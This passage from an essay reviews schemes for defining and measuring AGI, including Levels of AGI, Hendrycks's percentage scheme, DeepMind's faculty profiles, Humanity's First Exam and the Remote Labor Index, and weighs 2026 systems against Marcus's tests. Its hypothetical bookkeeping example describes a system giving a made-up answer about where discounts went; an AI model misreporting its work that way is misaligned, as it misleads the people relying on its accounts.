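The remaining principles concern what to test. Examiners should look at what a system can do and ignore how it does it. They should include metacognitive tasks, which require a system to monitor or manage its own thinking, but need not include physical ones. A system that could do a job should count even if the law keeps it out of that job. The tasks should be ones people value in real life, even when a computer can't score them.

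"Levels of AGI" places AI systems on a grid of performance against generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems in the 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None required | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
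| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

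A general system's level is the performance it reaches on most tasks. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues put them at level 1.

Morris and colleagues didn't specify how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and the 30th on the rest. The system is an Exceptional AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if it means 90%. They expected the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

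The levels help explain why two people can agree about what a machine does but disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues matched Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about language models to Emerging AGI, Legg's definition to Competent and OpenAI's Charter to Exceptional. They did not assign Marcus's definition to a level, but his phrase "comparable to" human intelligence would probably fit Competent.

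Two of Morris and colleagues' principles conflict in their rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator. They rated it Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, which fits their principle about potential. But most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work, and some bought prompts from specialists. Morris and colleagues therefore suggested that it might be only Competent in practice, which fits their principle about real life.

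"Levels of AGI" includes no test to go with its grid. It proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers could keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. A tester can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately.

### Why the process doesn't count

Morris and colleagues ignored processes for practical reasons. Like Turing, they separated the question of whether a machine thinks from the question of what it can do. The second question is easier to answer and matters more for the machine's effects on the world. They also pointed out that transformers, the design behind current language models, work well without learning the way people do, so a machine doesn't need to resemble the brain closely. They allowed that research into how models work internally might one day make measures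 of process useful.

This agrees with Marcus's definition, which prescribes no mechanism. But an examiner who looks only at performance would miss Chollet's point that a system may owe its skill to its builders' preparation. That preparation is part of the system's history, so the examiner can ask about it without deciding how the machine thinks. Morris and colleagues deal with it indirectly by making the ability to learn new skills one of the things to test. They reason that no developer can optimise a system beforehand for every possible use.

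### The well-educated adult

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, published a scheme that scores AI systems as a percentage. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult in “cognitive versatility and proficiency”, meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. Because the standard is one educated person, the system doesn't need the combined knowledge of every specialist. But a score of 100% means mastering everything in the tests, which few people with degrees have done.

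The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Scores on mental tests generally correlate, as the g factor reflects, but some correlate more strongly than others. For example, someone who remembers lists of words well is especially likely to remember stories well. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find clusters of closely correlated tests, and interpret each cluster as an ability.

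The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Kevin McGrew, a co-author of Hendrycks's who combined Carroll's work with Cattell and Horn's, lists ten primary broad abilities and six others that are mostly sensory or physical. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six and adapted the rest for machines. They call the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, although they refer readers to psychologists who dispute it.

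Each of the ten parts is worth 10 points.

| Part | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
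| Working memory | Put a short list of mostly made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer a factual question without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern won't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
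| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, released about two and a half years earlier. Most of the gain was in reasoning, mathematics, sound and vision, and none was in storing new long-term memories. Both models' internal settings were fixed after training, so they did not keep learning from their users. A long context window, which lets a model consider more text at once, can partly make up for this. Hendrycks and colleagues call that a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They thought it would take too much computation to work for jobs that build up weeks of experience.

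In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected that only memory storage would need a breakthrough, comparable in size to the first reasoning models in 2024, and that ordinary research and engineering would solve the rest. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

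In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, well behind current systems. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the scheme describes tasks and leaves the examiner to choose the best tests available. This keeps the scheme from going out of date when a particular benchmark does, but two careful examiners could give the same model different scores, so a difference of two or three points means little.

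### Two systems with 70%

A system that scores 7 out of 10 in each of the ten parts gets 70% overall. So does a system that scores 10 in seven parts and 0 in on-the-spot reasoning, memory storage and memory retrieval.

A small firm tries out systems A and B, which have the same total score, as bookkeepers. On the first day, the owner explains that discounts from one supplier belong in a separate account. System A makes some mistakes with the invoices, but it will probably remember the instruction long afterwards. System B does the first day's invoices perfectly, but by the next day it has forgotten the instruction and can't work out the rule from the earlier entries. When the owner asks where the discounts went, it gives a made-up answer. The owner would be foolish to treat the two systems as equals just because their total scores match.

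Adams and colleagues recall that psychologists began to question intelligence as a single capacity partly because two people with similar overall scores might differ a great deal in particular areas. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an overall score can hide such differences in AI systems too. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

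They also compare the mind to an engine that its weakest components hold back. That comparison is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores, because a sum lets strong parts compensate for weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give System A 7 out of 10 and System B zero. But it would also give GPT-5 zero, the same score as a machine that could do nothing.

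*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a compromise, on the grounds that a severe deficiency in one area usually impairs a person as a whole. It combines many kinds of average, from lenient ones that let strengths make up for weaknesses to strict ones that don't. GPT-5's score falls from 57% to about 24%. The lower score is probably a better warning to the bookkeeper's employer, but someone still had to choose how strict to be, a choice that reporting the ten scores separately avoids.

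### Profiles without a total

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They proposed comparing machines with people in ten faculties without combining the results. They complained that earlier schemes, including Chollet's and Hendrycks's, neither covered the full breadth of human cognition nor made robust comparisons with people.

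Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

Examiners would first give the system a wide range of private, independently checked tasks. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would report the percentage of people the system beat in each faculty. A system that fell behind people in even one faculty would not match the generality of human intelligence. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell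 and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They don't say where in this range AGI begins.

Requiring above-median performance in all ten faculties sets a higher standard than a typical person can meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it, since the chance of being above the median in each is one half. Human abilities correlate, so the real proportion is higher, but it must be well below half.

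The two schemes also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as another contortion because it can hide a model's unreliable memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. They recognise that a history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can look up the answers. They therefore let the permitted tools vary by test, and want human participants to have the same ones. Testing the whole system makes sense for a company choosing a product, but a researcher who wants to know why the product fails will need to remove some tools.

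Burnell and colleagues illustrated their profiles with hypothetical systems because many of the tests did not exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Several of these are close to what Marcus meant by flexibility, resourcefulness and knowing one's limits, so good tests were scarcest for the qualities his definition emphasises.

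### Weights, human tests and training for the exam

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every part the same weight to encourage breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights don't change the result much. GPT-5 would get 47.5% if memory storage counted three times, and about 64% if mathematics did. The weights also don't affect which systems reach 100%, because a system with full marks in every part gets 100% under any weights. The objection therefore applies to scores below 100%, such as Khoja's 95%, but not to the definition itself.

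Tests designed for people are a more serious problem. In 2023 Morris and colleagues warned that researchers must check whether such tests suit computers before using them. Khoja and Hiscott report results from Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a visual pattern. Models did worse than most people when they saw the puzzles as pictures, but the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when they were given written descriptions instead. The picture version, which measures reasoning in people with normal eyesight, had therefore partly measured the models' vision.

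Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, so an examiner can compare a poor result in reasoning with the results in vision. They can't remove it, because the ten parts come from studies of how scores vary among people, and a machine's abilities may cluster differently. Psychologists have spent decades studying how well people's test scores predict success at work, but there is little comparable evidence for machines. Burnell and colleagues, who rely just as heavily on human psychology, say that researchers still need to do this work for machines.

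Companies can also train a model on questions like those in the test. To counter this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones, and they don't accept success on their published examples as proof that a system can do the task. Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep the questions secret. Either defence will catch a model that has memorised answers, but a company could still train its model on many problems of the same kind. This hardly matters for general knowledge or algebra, which educated adults also learned at school. It is a much bigger problem for on-the-spot reasoning, because the test is supposed to show what a system does without such practice.

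### How much the schemes measure of Marcus's definition

On-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage are the parts of the Hendrycks scheme closest to flexibility. Together they are worth 20 points, so a system that scored zero on both could still reach 80%. The purest test of flexibility is a single item called adaptation, for which the scheme suggests the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to work out the rule, which the examiner changes without warning. This item is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse, and GPT-5 didn't earn it. Levels of AGI gives flexibility more importance by requiring a general system to be able to learn new skills, but it has no benchmark to test this.

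None of the schemes makes resourcefulness a separate category. The Hendrycks scheme comes close with a test of how many solutions a system can suggest for a practical problem, such as a child who won't go to school. A resourceful person also has to notice that the first solution has failed and try another.

One of the winning entries in Google's competition tests this second step. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes a game in which the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them. Halfway through, the goal changes. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, put five days into a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that it should have gathered gold early, but then added “I must finish what I started” and went on building.

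The game separates noticing failure from changing course well, and it could provide a score for resourcefulness. But it gives the player a short list of moves, whereas a cook without a rolling pin has to discover the alternatives. Its designer also acknowledges that success in such games may not carry over to real work.

Reliability gets even less weight than flexibility in the Hendrycks total. Avoiding invented facts is worth 4 points, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, while speed is worth 10. A system could therefore pass Khoja's 95% mark and still make things up constantly. Marcus did not contradict himself by signing the paper, because its definition requires 100%, which such a system would not reach. But the total gives little weight to flexibility and reliability, two of the qualities he had asked for.

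Levels of AGI covers reliability partly through performance and partly through metacognition, which includes a system's ability to judge when it needs help and to predict how well it will do. Burnell and colleagues also test metacognition. They note that a system may give very different results when it repeats the same task, and they treat this variation as a source of uncertainty in the score, but it also matters to anyone who depends on the system.

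A newer DeepMind test scores that variation directly. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam with 136 families of four easy questions, each made up of an original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout. The exam measures whether a model is right every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. This standard is strict even for a good system, because a model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four in a family right only about 89% of the time.

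zxsimon suggests a betting game to test whether a model can tell when to decline a question, which consistent answers don't show. The model can answer or abstain. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4 and abstaining costs nothing. To maximize its expected winnings, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. An examiner can then compare its choices with its accuracy, without relying on its stated confidence.

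## Whether the systems of 2026 meet the cognitive criteria

Some people declared that AGI had arrived before there were better tests of flexibility and resourcefulness. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in early 2026 that it was already here. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, calls Huang's working definition modest. It required only that an AI agent create a popular app worth a billion dollars before the app “kind of dies away”. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought that AI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. He expected AGI within a couple of years, but thought it would be “jagged”, meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at some very basic ones.

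Both men have something to sell. Academics have made a more careful case.

### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, made a fuller argument than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made for language models in 2023. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

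The essay informally defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do “almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do”. Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, explains that its criteria are breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within each.

Chen and colleagues assume that individual people have general intelligence. Gopnik and others deny this, and Chen and colleagues call that view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. On their assumption, general intelligence can't require anything that individual people lack. Nobody is perfect even in their own field, and nobody has mastered every cognitive task, so an AGI doesn't need to be perfect or universal. It also doesn't need to exceed people or work the way a brain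 does.

Chen and colleagues also argue that we should judge whether machines understand something as we judge whether other people do, by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. They find that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and conclude that these models have general intelligence if individual people do.

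The argument works well against anyone who demands perfection, but its inference from human shortcomings is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues answer objections one at a time, each with a comparison. To the objection that a language model has no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They compare its failure to begin tasks unprompted to that of the Oracle of Delphi. On its need for vast amounts of data, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They compare its fabrications to people's false memories. Each comparison suggests that general intelligence is possible with one deficiency, but it doesn't follow that it is possible with all of them together. Hawking, for example, chose his own problems and learned to speak from far less data than any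 language model needs.

Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, also noticed that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do but later calls requiring a body an “anthropocentric bias”. The two positions are compatible if controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but then the essay's definition, like every other that compares machines with people, has to specify which human abilities are cognitive.

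The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging machines by behaviour alone, because a large enough look-up table could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin considers this relevant evidence, not a bias. In his analogy, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making imitation apples.

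Maudlin is right that a system's history is relevant. But a table of stored answers can't include one that nobody has found, so solutions to open problems are better evidence for Chen and colleagues than good marks on questions with known answers. The larger gap in the essay is that its tiers are based on difficult achievements, not on how consistently a system performs or what it does when its usual method fails. A system could therefore reach the expert tier and still fail two of Marcus's four criteria.

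### The reply and its evidence

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus published a short response in Nature and a longer version online. They deny that doing well on benchmarks is enough to show general intelligence, though they accept that a general intelligence would presumably do well on them.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue that different processes can produce similar outputs. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did so with pictures they had never seen. They don't think the pigeons' success implies any flexible reasoning beyond the task. They also cite a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence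 or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input contained signs of uncertainty.

The news study is the better example because the difference in process also appears in behaviour, in how confident each group was. An examiner who recorded confidence as well as ratings would have caught it. The study therefore supports the narrower point that agreement on final answers is too little behaviour to judge the underlying process by, but not the reply's claim that similar behaviour provides “no insight” into that process. The reply's claim is also hard to reconcile with Marcus's own definition, which prescribed no mechanism.

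The other main argument is that benchmarks leave out novelty and reliability. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on similar synthetic data, and these models perform worse when conditions change even slightly. The reply mentions medical models that kept answering accurately when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after minor changes. A model that still gets a case right without the information a doctor would need has probably found a clue in the question. This suggests testing any benchmark by removing the necessary information and seeing whether the score falls.

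Later results have overtaken some of the other evidence:

- The reply discounts AI solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of these had stayed open through obscurity and not difficulty. Nobody can say that of the Riemann hypothesis, proved with Claude in November 2026.
- It describes models as struggling with long-horizon reasoning. In September 2026 a Claude model finished an 11-day formalisation of a famous proof with limited human guidance.
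- It cites studies from 2023 for the claim that models could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. Those studies predate every system now in use.

The reply also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That period won't end for years, and the estimate is weak evidence about intelligence whether or not it proves correct, because companies can be slow to adopt a capable machine.

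The criticism that models are sensitive to how a question is framed has held up better. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that leading models often answer three versions of an easy question correctly every time but fail the fourth.

### The five tests Marcus offered Musk

Marcus ordered the five tests in his letter from those that are easiest for most people to those that need great expertise. Musk would win if a single system passed at least three of them in 2029.

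In the table, "met" means a system has done substantially what the test describes. "Undecided" means current results make success plausible but do not establish it.

| Test | Verdict, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Undecided | Models still misread simple pictures |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Undecided | Models are strong with text but not fully consistent about implied meaning |
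| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Not met | Robotics has advanced, but not to this point |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or with a non-expert | Undecided | Size is no longer the obstacle, but freedom from bugs is hard to establish |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Met | Claude has formalised Fermat's Last Theorem |

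A fair version of the film test needs a new film, because a model may have read reviews and plot summaries of an old one. Kelly's exam gives some reason to doubt that models would pass, though the evidence is indirect because the exam uses still images. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. A viewer who loses track of which character left the room will misunderstand the scene. But a film repeats its important information in dialogue, and a viewer can miss many details and still follow the plot.

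The novel test should be easier for a language model. In the part of Kelly's exam that covers reasoning and language, including sarcasm and practical intent, the best models were fully consistent on about 89% of the question families. That part has only 18 families, so the true figure could be from 72% to 100%. The questions are also short, whereas a novel may require the reader to connect a remark in chapter two with a lie in chapter thirty. Marcus also didn't specify how many mistakes a reader may make under his requirement to answer "reliably".

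Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but that is a long way from a robot that can work as a cook in a stranger's kitchen.

The coding test has become difficult to judge. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* credits Fable 5.2 with building an operating system from scratch, and operating systems usually run to far more than 10,000 lines. But a working program can still contain bugs, and testing cannot prove that none remain. Few human programmers would pass if “bug-free” were read strictly. Marcus also excluded code that only glues existing libraries together, so a judge would have to read the code.

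The evidence is clearest for proofs. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) describes formal verification, in which researchers enter every step of a proof into software such as Lean, which checks it down to the most basic axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is about 129 pages long and relies on many earlier results. Verifying it took months, and an earlier version from 1993 contained an error.

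Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, this was the last theorem on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalisation challenges, a benchmark about 20 years old. The blogger was formalising a more modern proof when the result was announced. Claude worked from a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and also had to build a good deal of background theory in Lean. By November, according to Anthropic, its newer model could do the job in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time.

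It seems fair to count Marcus's test as met, because a system that can handle this proof and the theory behind it should handle most shorter ones. However, the test refers to “arbitrary proofs”, and one theorem is not a random sample. A strict referee could test a system on fifty published proofs chosen at random, including some that contain mistakes, as Wiles's first version did.

The lines of Lean might also count towards the coding test, because a computer checked every one. But a proof isn't a program that people use, and it starts from an exact statement rather than a non-expert's description of what they want.

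If Musk had taken the bet, he would have one clear success and need two more. These could come from the film, novel and code tasks, so he would not need the cooking task. The single-system rule would probably not stop him, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that model has both formalised the theorem and built the operating system.

AI's success on Marcus's tests has come in almost the opposite order from what his list would suggest. AI has clearly met only the test that is hardest for people. It has not clearly met the test of following a film, which most adults can do. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always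 got right, while counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. So a machine's success at a task that takes people years of training is poor evidence that it can do things any child can do.

### Reliability: the same easy question, sixteen times

Humanity's First Exam provides the most direct evidence on reliability. Kelly and colleagues started with elementary AI mistakes that people had posted on social media after new models came out, then wrote their own questions of the same kinds. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to say how many of those in front are not steaming.

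Each model answered each of the 544 questions six times. The results were used to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

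If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The leading models did much better because they get some questions wrong repeatedly and most of the others right every time.

The errors are often hard to predict because the difficult questions have nothing obvious in common. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although human checkers had found the same logic in all four. A user who had watched a model pass the other three would have had no reason to expect it to fail the fourth. This is very close to the pattern Marcus called pointillistic in 2020.

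Some mistakes also suggest that a model relied on a question's similarity to familiar ones and missed its details. In 8% of the wrong answers, it either solved the familiar version of a puzzle that the examiners had changed or accepted a false premise.

However, Marcus's definition requires only reliability comparable to a person's, and by that standard the exam is much weaker evidence against the models. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right. The twelve best models all scored higher than that on a single try across the full exam, even though Kelly and colleagues had selected the questions in a way that favoured people. They kept only questions that some model had failed in trials and that at least three out of four people had answered correctly.

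Nobody tested the people for consistency. If someone had a 90.8% chance of answering each version correctly and their errors were independent, they would get all four right on one attempt at each only 68% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because a person who can count the mugs in one picture can usually count them in the next. Until people answer all four versions several times each, the exam can't establish whether the leading models are less consistent than people. It also can't measure how often models fail in everyday use, since its questions were chosen to expose their failures.

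The errors don't all have the same bearing on intelligence. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. Letting a model reason for longer hardly helped with these, but it helped a great deal with symbols and text. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but on vision questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Poor eyesight doesn't count against a person's general intelligence, so it seems reasonable to count the vision errors more against a model's usefulness than against its intelligence. Errors on the altered puzzles are stronger evidence against a model's intelligence, because the model was given the full text.

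The exam provides little evidence about the other half of reliability, which is knowing when one might be wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases where they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so the difference could reflect better judgement or just more frequent hedging.

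### Flexibility: freelance projects and closed roads

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 self-contained projects from the freelance market, in 23 domains including architecture, game development and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, an average of over 25 hours per project. One client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

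*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is good evidence of breadth, and some evidence of flexibility. Each project comes with its own brief and files, and one general model attempts all of them, so the results don't come from separate specialist programs. A typical adult would fail nearly every project, and no single professional works in all 23 domains. However, Fable 5.2 is compared with a professional in each field, and it still falls short in most cases.

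The 16-fold increase overstates the growth in flexibility because companies know what freelance work looks like and can train their models on similar jobs. The Center for AI Safety has also given the agents a better setup, which now includes a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. These conditions are sensible for testing what a model can do, but they make it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model.

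The score also depends heavily on the judge. The centre built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, whereas human judges had given it 6.25%. Human-judged scores on this index may therefore not be comparable with automated scores elsewhere.

Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. The models failed to transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours. These results are evidence against the idea that task length is the main obstacle, and they make it hard to predict from one success what else a model can do.

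Flexibility also means coping when conditions change, and a self-contained project tests little of that because its brief stays the same throughout. The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing ordinary employment by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the marking scheme. This does not mean they could take over 65% of the tasks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

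These results come from one small organisation and don't separate poor flexibility from lack of skill, but they suggest that a model can produce acceptable work for a stranger more easily than it can hold a job. An employee knows what colleagues tried last month and what the director dislikes. The models are at a disadvantage in acquiring this knowledge if they can't store new long-term memories, like GPT-5 in the Hendrycks scheme.

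Driverless cars offer a different kind of evidence. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from freeways after several of its cars had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported the restrictions along with Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

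The two findings are compatible because ordinary driving makes up nearly all of those miles and so dominates the crash rate. A car can be excellent at ordinary driving and still mishandle a closed road. The closures are better evidence about flexibility, because a learner driver who has never seen a row of patrol cars across a freeway would know to stop. But this evidence is limited, since human drivers also enter closed roads sometimes and the reports don't compare the rates. Waymo also said that nobody was hurt, so the cars may have been safe despite their mistakes.

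Marcus had warned about this kind of unusual situation in his letter to Musk. He quoted a 2016 interview in which he had said that the great triumph of Google's self-driving car project (later Waymo) in late 2015 was learning to recognise leaves. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Evidently a system can become very useful, and safer than people by one important measure, without solving the problem he described. However, Waymo's cars are narrow AI, so their mistakes are no evidence that Claude or GPT would make the same ones.

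### Resourcefulness: a new proof

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

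Every known method had failed on this problem for more than 160 years, so whoever found the proof had no existing solution to copy and had to find another way, as resourcefulness requires. The proof is therefore much better evidence of resourcefulness than the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, where Wiles had already supplied the approach and Claude had to work out the details.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus might answer as they did about the Erdős problems. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said that those solutions mainly reflected rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques, not new strategies. Even if that were also true of the Riemann proof, it would be a poor objection under this criterion, because searching and recombining is one way to be resourceful if it produces something that works. The Apollo 13 engineers also worked with what was already on board.

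The more serious difficulty is deciding whose resourcefulness the proof shows. Alpöge chose the direction at the start, and choosing a promising direction may be the most resourceful part of solving a problem. In his description, he gives Claude most of the credit for the end of the work but doesn't say who had the decisive idea. The proof is clear evidence that a person and Claude together could find a new method, but weaker evidence that Claude would have found one given only the statement of the problem. We also can't tell from one success how many other problems people and models tried and failed to solve.

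Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for resourcefulness. Lean accepts or rejects each step a model writes, so the model always finds out when an attempt has failed, whereas the cook has to notice the dough tearing. A mathematician also doesn't run out of equipment halfway through. So the proof doesn't show how a model would cope with a missing tool, or with a failure that no program reports.

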